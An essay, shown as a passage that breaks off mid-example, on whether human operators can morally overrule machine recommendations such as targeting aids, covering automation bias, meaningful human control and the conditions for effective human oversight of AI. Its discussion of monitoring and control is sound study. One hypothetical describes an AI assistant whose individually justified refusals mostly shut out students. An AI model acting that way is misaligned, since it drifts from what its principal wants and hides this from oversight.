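# Can a human operator's moral judgement overrule a machine's recommendation? The part played by understanding, training and skill

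## What does it mean to overrule a machine on moral grounds?

Many machines recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Programs recommend targets to soldiers, drug doses to doctors, manoeuvres to pilots and benefit decisions to welfare officials. The operator is the person who receives such a recommendation and may accept or refuse it. The operator overrides the machine by refusing or reversing what it recommends or is about to do. Some overrides correct a factual error, as when a doctor sees that the program has the wrong weight for a patient. Others rest on a moral judgement, a judgement about what ought to be done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from psychology, law and computer science, counts both detecting inaccurate outputs and judging whether outputs are just and fair among an overseer's tasks.

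An invented case helps to distinguish the two. An operator in a command post is using a targeting aid, a program that combines drone video, phone signals and records of past movements. The program shows a pickup truck and recommends a strike. It gives a 90 per cent probability that the four men with the truck are fighters, and an estimate of two bystanders. Nothing will happen until the operator presses "approve" or "refuse". The operator looks at the video and hesitates.

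### Three reasons to hesitate

An operator who thinks that the men are not fighters has a factual objection. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gives two examples of how an observer can get such facts wrong. One might think that people loading muckrakes onto a truck are loading rifles, or that a man with a rifle is an enemy when he is shooting a wolf that hunts his goats. Sharkey presents both as errors of quick human thinking, so the operator's own view of the facts is not a reliable standard either. An operator with a factual objection may have no moral disagreement with the recommendation, and would then have approved it if the men had been fighters.

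Or the operator may accept both numbers on the screen and still think that two bystanders are too many to kill for the sake of four junior fighters. This weighing objection has a counterpart in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates, but it sets no ratio between the two. Dorsey (2026), in *The Erosion of Humane Judgement in Targeting*, describes this judgement as contextual and qualitative, and warns that over-reliance on computational models may displace it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes much the same complaint about statistical inference replacing legal judgement. The complaint is strongest if people weigh such harms tolerably well without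 a computer's help, and whether they do is a separate question.

Now suppose that the men have climbed out of the truck and stand with their hands up. The online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists raising one's hands, throwing away weapons and showing a white flag among the usual signs of surrender. A fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender is *hors de combat*, out of the fight, and the ICRC explains that nobody may attack him so long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. An operator who refuses for this reason has a prohibition objection. The prohibition applies however large the military gain, even if one of the four men is a general and no bystander is within a mile.

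Only the weighing objection and the prohibition objection are moral disagreements. An objection is moral, rather than factual, if the operator would still refuse after accepting every factual estimate behind the recommendation. An operator who accepts the figure of 90 per cent but holds that a one-in-ten chance of killing civilians is too high may seem to be disputing a fact, but this is a kind of weighing objection, about how much doubt is acceptable in a strike. The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

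In practice, the moral objections depend heavily on the facts. An operator can't object that the men are surrendering without having seen their hands, or that there are too many bystanders without some idea of how many there are. The ICRC points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a person's status and protection can also change rapidly before a strike. It is discussing weapons that fire without further human intervention, but the point also applies to the targeting aid, because a probability computed from this morning's phone signals doesn't reflect what the men did a minute ago. An operator with sound principles but a poor view of the road may therefore approve a strike without realising it is wrong.

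Saying that an operator disagrees with a machine is convenient but imprecise. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, insists that such systems execute processes and do not decide anything. In the targeting-aid case, people chose the probability at which the program recommends a strike and the maximum number of bystanders. An operator who overrides the recommendation on moral grounds sets aside those people's choices in the case of this truck.

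### Advice, approval and veto

The targeting aid only makes recommendations, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human input. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, trace how each can do unintended harm. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to a death, while one by a decision aid does harm only if a person acts on it. They add that the distinction can blur in practice, depending on how armed forces deploy the systems.

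An operator is usually described as being in or on the loop. A machine with a person in the loop does nothing until that person approves, while a machine with a person on the loop acts unless that person stops it. Wood also describes systems off the loop, which nobody can guide or stop after launch.

The effect of hesitation depends on whether the machine needs the operator's approval to fire. In the targeting-aid case the operator is in the loop, so the men live while the operator hesitates. If the program instead fired after twenty seconds unless the operator stopped it, the men would die if the operator hesitated that long. Armed forces have used such supervised weapons for several years. The ICRC mentions close-in weapon systems and active protection systems, which are defensive weapons that let a human user cancel or suspend an attack. Moral objections to their use will be rare, because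 they usually target missiles and other projectiles, which cannot surrender, but objections become common when the targets are people.

Sharkey sorts the possible arrangements into five levels and passes judgement on each.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Verdict of Sharkey |
|---|---|---|
| A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No attack | Ideal |
| A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | No attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
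| A program selects a target and a person must approve it | No attack | Unacceptable |
| A program selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it | Attack | Unacceptable |
| A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Attack | Unacceptable |

The targeting-aid case falls in the third row, so Sharkey would reject it even though a person approves every strike. He argues that people tend to accept a lone suggestion, and cites an experiment on supervising missiles in which operators became less accurate when the computer was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that approval can fail, but hardly shows that it must. Sharkey's evidence against the short veto is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

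Wood comes close to the opposite view. In Wood's account, a commander who sends an anti-tank weapon only where there are no civilian bulldozers, or only at night when farmers are at home, controls the weapon through those limits, even if nobody can call it back. An officer in the loop who defers to one suggestion after another from a decision aid may control nothing. The argument assumes that commanders act in good faith and know what their weapons cannot do. Limits set in advance are also better at protecting civilian bulldozers than at handling surrender, which may come after the launch. Still, Sharkey and Wood agree that the presence of a person with a button shows very little about whether a human is in control.

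### The right to refuse and the ability to refuse

The operator in the targeting-aid case may formally refuse any strike, but working conditions could remove most of the ability to do so. This would happen if the screen showed the probability but no video, a new recommendation arrived every twenty seconds, and a superior wanted a written explanation for each refusal but not for approvals.

In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that human oversight in recent military uses of AI nominally meets the requirement of a human in the loop, while incentives, political pressure and the opacity of the systems undermine it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver". Gaube and colleagues write that people's capacity to intervene depends on understanding enough to recognise when action is necessary and having enough control to carry it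 out. Where the design is poor, they write, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

Wood reports that the United States Department of Defense wants autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators. Such a rule governs the weapon and assumes that the operators have been trained.

### Giving way without deciding to

An operator can fail to override a machine without having judged that the machine was right. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A harmless example is dressing for the day based on a phone's weather forecast without looking out of the window.

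Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, distinguishes two errors that result. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. For example, a driver follows a navigation system past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for hospital staff, gives an example: staff rely on software to warn them of an excessive dose and do not react when no warning comes.

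A complacent operator checks an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. For example, parents are complacent if they stop looking in on a baby because the monitor is quiet, even though they know it loses its signal. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and found complacency when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

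One of Skitka's experiments indicates the size of the effect. Eighty students did simulated flight tasks on a computer, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced such events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes erred and that the other instruments never did. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and only one student followed none.

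The students did not do this out of blind faith, since they put the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent, below the actual 94 per cent. Those who had the aid also responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 per cent against 84 per cent for those without it. But the students had little at stake and were reading gauges, so the figures are not direct evidence of how often people abandon a moral judgement.

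The errors still matter to moral overrides because they can keep an operator from considering a moral objection at all. An operator who approves the strike on the truck because the program recommended it, without looking at the video, never considers the objection that the men are surrendering. An omission error has the same effect when a bus pulls up beside the truck, the count of bystanders stays at two, and the operator does not notice.

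### Two claims about the operator

Two claims run through most discussions of such cases, and they are easy to confuse.

The ability claim is that an operator can really overrule a machine on moral grounds only with an understanding of the situation and the training and skill to act on it. Wood says of human control in general that "competence is key". An operator who presses "refuse" at random will stop some wrongful strikes, but this isn't really overruling the machine on moral grounds, because the refusals respond to nothing about the people on the screen. A soldier who refuses to take part in any strike is a harder case, because that refusal is plainly moral yet requires no training or knowledge of the particular target. The ability claim is therefore plausible only for selective refusal, where the operator approves some recommendations and refuses others for reasons that fit each case.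 The understanding and skill required still vary from case to case. A novice may recognise raised hands in a clear picture, but an operator must know what the strike is for to judge whether two bystanders are too many.

The wrongdoing claim is that people who have the understanding, training and skill may still act immorally. An operator may see the raised hands, know the law, and still approve the strike out of revenge. The power to overrule that lets an operator spare the men also lets the operator kill them when the program recommends holding fire. An operator may also sincerely approve or refuse a strike because of a mistaken principle.

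The wrongdoing claim does not follow from the ability claim, which lists only what an operator needs in order to overrule a machine. The ability claim could be true even if every competent operator behaved well, as would roughly be the case if nobody did wrong knowingly, a view traditionally credited to Socrates. The wrongdoing claim therefore needs separate evidence from cases in which the operator understood, could have acted otherwise, and did wrong. Gaube and colleagues allow for such cases when they list motivation alongside knowledge and skills among the human factors in oversight.

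The wrongdoing claim also does not refute the ability claim. A cruel expert is a counterexample only to the stronger thesis that competence guarantees right conduct. A counterexample to the ability claim would be an operator who lacks the understanding or the training but still consistently refuses the right strikes for the right reasons. Similarly, if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, then training is not enough, but it may still be necessary. The expert who approves the strike on the surrendering men is to blame partly because this operator saw what was happening and had the ability to refuse.

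## What gives an operator real power to overrule?

Blaming an operator for approving a strike on surrendering men makes sense only if the operator controlled that decision. Philosophers have worked out what such control involves mainly in the debate about free will, with ordinary actions in mind. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts one account from that debate to people who act through machines.

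### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have guidance control over it. This requires that the process that produces the decision responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A process responds to reasons if it lets the person recognise strong reasons for or against an action, and act on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who could help someone in the street without serious risk. They accept that helping would be right, but the phobia makes it extremely difficult for them to go outside. Potent drugs, brain lesions and coercive threats can excuse people for similar reasons.

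As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises the account, the process must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, but need only lead them to act on reasons in some. This is why people who knowingly do wrong remain responsible. Suppose the operator who approves the strike out of revenge would have refused if a superior had been watching. This operator recognised the reason to refuse and was capable of refusing.

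The process is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. To do that, they must believe, on evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Brainwashing and subliminal persuasion prevent a person from meeting this condition. Someone who knowingly tosses a coin to settle an important matter still meets it, because they have to answer for the result. The same is true of an operator who decides at the start of a shift to approve whatever the program recommends.

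A person can be responsible for a decision without having been able to change the outcome. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes guidance control from regulative control, which requires genuine alternatives, and argues that responsibility doesn't require the latter. If a fault has disconnected the "refuse" button, the strike will go ahead whatever the operator presses. An operator who doesn't know about the fault might see the surrendering men and willingly press "approve". On Fischer's view, this operator can be responsible for approving the strike, even though they couldn't have overruled the machine. Overruling requires a real alternative, so we can't tell who has the power to overrule from a theory of responsibility alone.

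### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control, a phrase from the political debate about autonomous weapons, stands for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so morally responsible for them. Early attempts to define it mentioned training. According to the presentation *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2015 that operators must make informed and conscious decisions, have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, and be properly trained.

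Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a more general theory. They treat the machine as part of the process by which people decide, so in the targeting-aid case the process includes the operator, the program and the screen between them. They recast the demand that the process respond to reasons as a tracking condition, and the demand that it be the person's own as a tracing condition.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a television viewer who leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play,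 and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and switches off, convinced that he is this year's champion. Federer does go on to win, but the viewer did not know it, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

Whether a weapon passes the test depends on what it would do if the facts were different. A method of detecting children at a target must report them if, and only if, they are there. A good record isn't enough to pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies, apparently very well, by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. They accept that real systems will make some errors, and suggest setting a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

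The targeting aid could be right that the men are fighters and still recommend the strike just as firmly if their hands were up. The program would then fail to track surrender, but the operator and the program together might still track it, provided the operator would notice the raised hands and refuse. An override is therefore one way for the whole system to respond to reasons that the program misses. An operator who would approve the strike whether or not the men were surrendering does not help the system track surrender.

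Tracing follows responsibility for an outcome back to earlier decisions. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Where machines are involved, responsibility may trace back to other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person among those who design or use the system "understands or is in the position to understand the capabilities of the system" and its possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that "others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them" because of those effects and their own role.

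One person must meet both demands, which is hard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training or experience. Although nobody intends misuse, no one meets the tracing condition, which creates what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

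Tracing also gives operators a reason to act before the first recommendation appears. In an emergency, pilots normally defer to a modern aircraft's collision-avoidance system, but they can override it. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check in advance, or have others check, whether such a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this and later finds no way to avoid a collision may be responsible for it. If the pilot was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to designers or others who acted earlier. Similarly, an operator who starts a shift knowing that the video feed is broken can't excuse a wrongful approval by blaming the blank screen.

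### Four conditions on the operator

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look instead at the individual who oversees a machine. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective at it if and only if the person meets four conditions:

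- Causal power: the person has "the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world.
- Epistemic access: the person has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".
- Self-control: the person "can decide for any path of action" in the situation and, having decided, follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: the person's intentions are "fitting for their role (or some other relevant standard)".

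They hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. This gives their formula:

Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

Effectiveness comes in degrees, and words such as "sufficient" are vague on purpose because how much power or knowledge a person needs depends on the task. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard a program's ranking.

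An operator in the command post who sees the raised hands and wants to spare the men can press "refuse", but has no causal power if the button doesn't work. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. A working button can be nearly as useless if the operator has only a split second to press it. An operator without the authority to refuse may be no better off, and Gaube and colleagues list authority, alongside skill, willingness and situation awareness, among the things that make a person able to intervene. People seem to notice when they lack a meaningful choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without one felt less causally connected to a drone crash, and less knowledgeable, than participants who had one.

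Without epistemic access, the button works but the screen shows no video. The operator is free to refuse, but can't do so in response to the surrender, because they can't see it. Sterz and colleagues ask that the operator know enough, though not everything, to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what the operator can do about it and what would happen as a result.

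An operator who lacks self-control may have the video and the button but be unable to use them. Sterz and colleagues mention severe sleep deprivation, intoxication and work so dull that a normal person's attention is bound to wander. On their account, a worker who sees a robot about to injure a colleague and instinctively hits the stop button still counts as self-controlled, because self-control does not require slow deliberation.

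The vengeful operator lacks only fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overwrites its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, describe fitting intentions as being motivated to do the job properly. Motivation alone is not enough, since the racist may be highly motivated to discriminate. Less sinister pressures can also affect an operator's intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they expect to have trouble explaining their decision.

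### The two claims in these terms

A vengeful operator can still overrule a machine, even if only to kill men whom the program would spare. Good intentions therefore affect how an operator uses the power to overrule, but the power itself consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control.

In these terms, the understanding that the ability claim requires is epistemic access. Training and skill can help an operator gain and keep the conditions for overruling, for example by helping them spot a bad recommendation, carry out a difficult intervention or notice when their attention is slipping. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions because they take it to mean knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. They still think that someone without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective, "if they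 even can be effective at all".

The account therefore supports the ability claim more firmly on understanding than on training. Epistemic access is one of its conditions, but a novice with a clear picture of the situation, a simple button and knowledge of the rule on surrender could meet them all. Many real systems do require training, because the picture is hard to read or the intervention is hard to perform, but this is not true by definition.

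The wrongdoing claim mostly concerns fitting intentions. Causal power, epistemic access and self-control don't supply these intentions, so even a highly trained operator can lack them. Sterz and colleagues say that training can improve intentions by teaching people what the job requires. This would help an operator who had misunderstood the job, but not one who understood it and wanted revenge.

### Control in the service of bad ends

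Meaningful human control is also compatible with wrongdoing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of armed conflict, but uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon responds to the battlefield features that matter to the commander's plan and does what the commander wants. They conclude that the system meets both the tracking and tracing conditions, and that the commander is clearly culpable. They consider meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

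People invoked the principle of human control to prevent atrocities, but control has to be compatible with bad ends if it is to be a basis for blame. If a weapon counted as controlled only when it did good, every war crime committed with one would count as a loss of control, and the commander would have an excuse. The principle helps to prevent unintended harm, but deliberate harm requires other safeguards.

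### Are the four conditions enough?

Sterz and colleagues support their list by arguing that people can usually reduce a risk reliably only if some action would avert it, they can perform that action, they know about the risk and the action, and they want to avert the risk. This is a good argument that each condition is necessary, but it doesn't show that someone who meets all four will succeed.

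Suppose that the operator is well rested and wants to protect people who surrender, and that both the video and the button work. The last forty recommendations were sound, so the operator approves the strike on the truck without checking the video. The operator could have checked it and refused. Sterz and colleagues define self-control as an ability, and an operator can have an ability without using it. They suggest that such carelessness might be a failure of self-control or a sign that the person's intentions no longer fit the role.

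That reply treats every lapse as proof that a condition was missing, so no case could show that the four conditions are insufficient. It seems more useful to read them as conditions for being in a position to overrule a machine well. An operator can then meet all four and still fail, through a lapse or by reasonably trusting a video feed that turns out to be false.

### Sincere moral mistakes

Some operators do wrong without ill will. One might see the raised hands but sincerely believe that fighters lose all protection once they have taken up arms, even if they surrender. This mistake is moral rather than factual. Veluwenkamp draws the same distinction with a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. She may be wrong about whether it will rain, or she may not realise that rain is a reason to take one.

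It isn't obvious which of the four conditions the mistaken operator fails to meet. Sterz and colleagues say that epistemic access sometimes includes knowledge of "normative, social, or cultural domains", and that a person must know which effects of an intervention are most desirable. On that reading the operator lacks epistemic access. But their definition of moral responsibility requires epistemic access, so the operator would not be responsible for the deaths. A sincere racist in the admissions office could offer the same excuse, although Sterz and colleagues use the racist as an example of bad intentions.

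One could instead treat moral mistakes as failures to have fitting intentions. The operator intends to kill people who have surrendered, which doesn't fit the role whatever the operator believes. This view keeps the operator responsible, but it may be too harsh on someone whose instructors taught a false rule and who had no chance to learn better.

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, responsibility depends on what a person is able to recognise, not only on what the person believes at the moment. An operator who has heard the rule on surrender, and would see its force if a colleague raised it, can recognise the reason and is responsible for ignoring it. An operator who could not have recognised it has a much better excuse. Responsibility can also be traced to earlier choices, so someone who skipped the course on the laws of war may be responsible for not knowing them. Wrongdoing can therefore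 come from moral ignorance as well as from bad intentions.

The weighing objection is harder, because there may be no agreed answer to learn. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people who give instructions to AI systems are often morally uncertain, and that reasonable people in the same position may set different priorities in good faith. Two conscientious operators might disagree about whether two bystanders are too many, and their disagreement alone would not show that either lacks knowledge or has bad intentions.

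### Control that lies elsewhere

A system can be under meaningful human control even if its operator has no power over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to come from designers, programmers, legislators or other people. They report a dispute over whether a human operator must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. Peter Asaro and others hold that this is necessary. Mark Roorda replies that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control without it, if the commanders who deploy the weapon have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's.

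Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people need not be close to a weapon in time or space to control it, but doubt that current procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes how accurate and destructive the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, whether anyone could switch it off at once, and how well its operators are trained. Requiring commanders to assess all this doesn't ensure that they are able to.

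Baum and colleagues make a more positive case for control in advance. They discuss AI agents, which carry out long series of small actions. Their example is an assistant that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting there is a good reason, such as a full calendar, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person in charge to set the agent's purposes, limits and values before it starts, along with the conditions for handing a decision back to a human, and to revise all of these after inspecting what it did.

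An operator who judges one strike at a time might find each recommendation defensible and miss that the program consistently allows more harm to bystanders in one district than in another. Whoever sets the program's limits is better placed to correct this. But Baum and colleagues describe their proposal as a complement to intervention during use. Limits set in advance work badly when people surrender, so someone who is watching still needs the power to refuse a strike.

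Under the formula of Sterz and colleagues, an operator and the organisation that deploys the system are both responsible for a risk if each has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. A commander's control therefore doesn't excuse an operator who could have refused, and an operator who couldn't refuse gains no power from it.

### Whose reasons does the system track?

Ideally, the theory would identify who is in control when there are several people in the chain. Some of its supporters have used tracking for this, reasoning that the people whose reasons a system follows are responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp argues that this doesn't work as they present it.

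Veluwenkamp first distinguishes motivating from normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, such as the belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Several writers on meaningful human control describe the reasons a system should track as intentions or plans, which are motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks they must mean normative reasons. Drug addicts act on strong motivating reasons but lack control because they can't act on the good reasons to stop. If the theory is appealing because it draws on accounts of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's, it has to be about the same kind of reasons.

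This makes the commander's unlawful attack harder to classify. The commander was motivated to attack, but the balance of normative reasons was presumably against it, so a weapon that carried out the attack did not track those reasons. The verdict that the system was under meaningful human control can still be correct if the ability to track reasons belongs to the commander and the weapon together, because the commander could have recognised the reasons against the attack and withheld the weapon.

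Veluwenkamp's second step is to ask whose reasons these are. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If so, the reason not to kill surrendering men belongs equally to the operator, the commander and the programmer. Even if a system tracks that reason perfectly, this doesn't show which of them is responsible.

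He sees three ways to resolve this. Supporters of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would put them at odds with many versions of consequentialism. They could return to motivating reasons and find another foundation for the theory. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and rely on tracing for that, which he finds most plausible.

Baum and colleagues give a different reply: the relevant reasons do belong to someone in particular, because they come with a person's role, as a supervisor's duties to particular students do. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone occupies such a role. The reply works well for the research leader's correspondence but is less convincing for surrender, because everyone in the chain of command has the same duty not to attack people who are *hors de combat*. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution fits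 that case better because it uses tracking to establish whether the strike would stop if the men raised their hands, and tracing to establish who is responsible if it doesn't.

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) draws on the theory of value and of rational choice to argue that there is a further gap in how the framework treats reasons. Even without that criticism, tracking offers limited guidance on the weighing objection. A system can follow the relevant reasons to a particular answer only if they favour one, and the reasons for and against accepting two civilian deaths may not.

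## When should an operator overrule, and when defer?

An operator who can refuse a recommendation still has to decide whether to. If the machine is right more often than the operator, refusing may do more harm than good. But the recommendation may also not account for something the operator can see.

### The case for deferring

People often rely on better-informed sources, as when a tourist follows a mountain guide. In *Computers in control*, Kuflik (1999) argues that relying on a machine can be just as reasonable. He thinks people ought to use a computer's memory, speed and stamina to correct their shortcomings, and that autonomous moral agents can defer to greater expertise, "whether human or cybernetic".

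Kuflik argues that people who give a machine authority can't reasonably give up background oversight. They must be prepared to check from time to time whether it is still doing what they authorised it to do, and to withdraw its authority if necessary. An operator might therefore accept the targeting aid's identifications for a whole shift, provided that someone regularly compares them with what patrols later find. Kuflik also warns that people become more fallible if they rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the human experience behind the programs.

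Some writers on medicine go further and treat deferring as almost a duty. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses two examples. Bjerring and Busch hold that doctors who meet their epistemic obligations will align their verdicts with those of a superior system, though they worry about the effect on patient-centred care. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and a program that disagree about a skin cancer with similar confidence. They think it would be reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, since the program has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

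Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma reply that researchers often exaggerate claims that machines outperform doctors, and that good performance doesn't make a program an expert whose judgement is final. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine deny in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can have genuine expertise.

The dispute is largely about whether a machine's output should replace the operator's own evidence or be added to it. The philosopher Arnon Keren defines an authority as someone whose word gives others a reason to disregard the rest of their evidence. Disregarding that evidence makes sense if the authority has already taken it into account, but much less sense if the operator has information that the machine lacks. Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care*, give the example of programs that predict whether a patient will misuse opioids. Doctors often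 find these programs more credible than the patients, and so dismiss what the patients tell them.

People can also defer because they wrongly assume that a machine has better information than they do. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports that two warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they thought its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked.

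### Defying a machine that one cannot check

Jeroen van den Hoven has argued since the 1990s that some users have little choice but to defer, which he regards as a threat to their moral responsibility. He and Pozzi apply the argument to doctors. They argue that an AI system arguably gives doctors the most advanced support available, so doctors have a moral reason to follow it, and only solid independent grounds would justify refusing. In an intensive care unit, where a program may predict that a patient's circulation is about to fail, doctors often have neither the time nor the means to find such grounds. Doctors who refuse anyway take a moral risk that they can't justify "then and there".

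*Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) describes this as the point at which a person who cannot check an output becomes obliged to comply with it. In *AI and Ethics*, a talk at the European Parliament, van den Hoven (2023) says that the person is then "effectively reduced to a component of the system".

*How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) sets out and criticises van den Hoven's original version of the argument. Van den Hoven described a work environment in which users can't monitor what the computers are doing, must decide quickly without outside help, and use a system that may contain errors. These conditions prevent users from questioning the system as they would a human expert. He called users "epistemically enslaved" if they work in such an environment and have good reason to trust claims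 they can't assess. He concluded that they are not morally responsible for the disasters that result, because they can't think for themselves about what to do or account to others for what they did.

Rooksby objects that this kind of dependence is too common to excuse people, since drivers depend on their mechanics in much the same way. Dependence also doesn't force anyone to believe a machine. An air traffic controller might see a plane heading for a runway that the computer shows as clear. The controller may believe that the runway is blocked but still accept the computer's information as a basis for action, because the computer is usually more reliable. If a crash follows, the controller can say that deferring was rational, but not that it was unavoidable.

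Users may also have a choice about how to act on information they can't check. Rooksby discusses French police officers who shot and killed the driver of a car because a computer wrongly listed it as stolen. Even if they had to believe the car was stolen, nobody had told them to shoot. Rooksby concludes that they could be responsible for what they did with the false information.

The same distinction limits van den Hoven's argument in the targeting-aid case. An operator who can't check the 90 per cent probability that the men are fighters has little basis for a factual objection. But accepting the figure doesn't settle whether two bystanders are too many, or whether anyone may attack men with their hands up. So the argument is weaker against moral objections, at least when the operator can see the facts they depend on.

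Whether to defer also depends on what happens if the machine is wrong. In intensive care, following a false warning may lead to an unnecessary examination, whereas following a false identification in the command post means killing someone. The operator there can't verify whether striking or refusing is right, and the legal presumption of civilian status still applies. A program with a good record may reduce the doubt about who the men are, but the operator has to justify striking as well as refusing.

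Van den Hoven's own remedy is what he calls meta-task responsibility, the duty to make sure in advance that one can do one's task without causing harm. His example is pilots and their collision-avoidance system. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he assigns this duty to IT professionals as well as users. Rooksby thinks it demands too much of individual employees, who can't be expected to find programming errors that even the designers might miss. A junior employee may also be unable to tell whether a false entry came from the computer or from a superior. Rooksby would give the duty to the organisation first, and have it allocate the checks fairly, with enough time to carry them out. Employees can still contribute by reflecting on the system when they are not under pressure, and by reporting anything odd.

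### When refusing reduces error

Whether an operator's refusals help overall depends on three rates. The machine's error rate, e, is the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The operator's hit rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator refuses, and the false-override rate, f, is the share of right recommendations that the operator refuses. For simplicity, assume that refusing a wrong recommendation always corrects the error and that refusing a right one is always a mistake.

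If nobody reviews the recommendations, the error rate is e. If the operator reviews them all, some errors come from wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, and others from right ones that the operator refuses:

Error rate after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces the number of errors if this is less than e, which simplifies to:

eh > (1 − e)f

In an invented example, a machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and its operator refuses 60 per cent of its wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of its right ones. The 60 per cent is fairly generous to the operator, since the students in Skitka's experiment resisted only about a third of the aid's wrong instructions.

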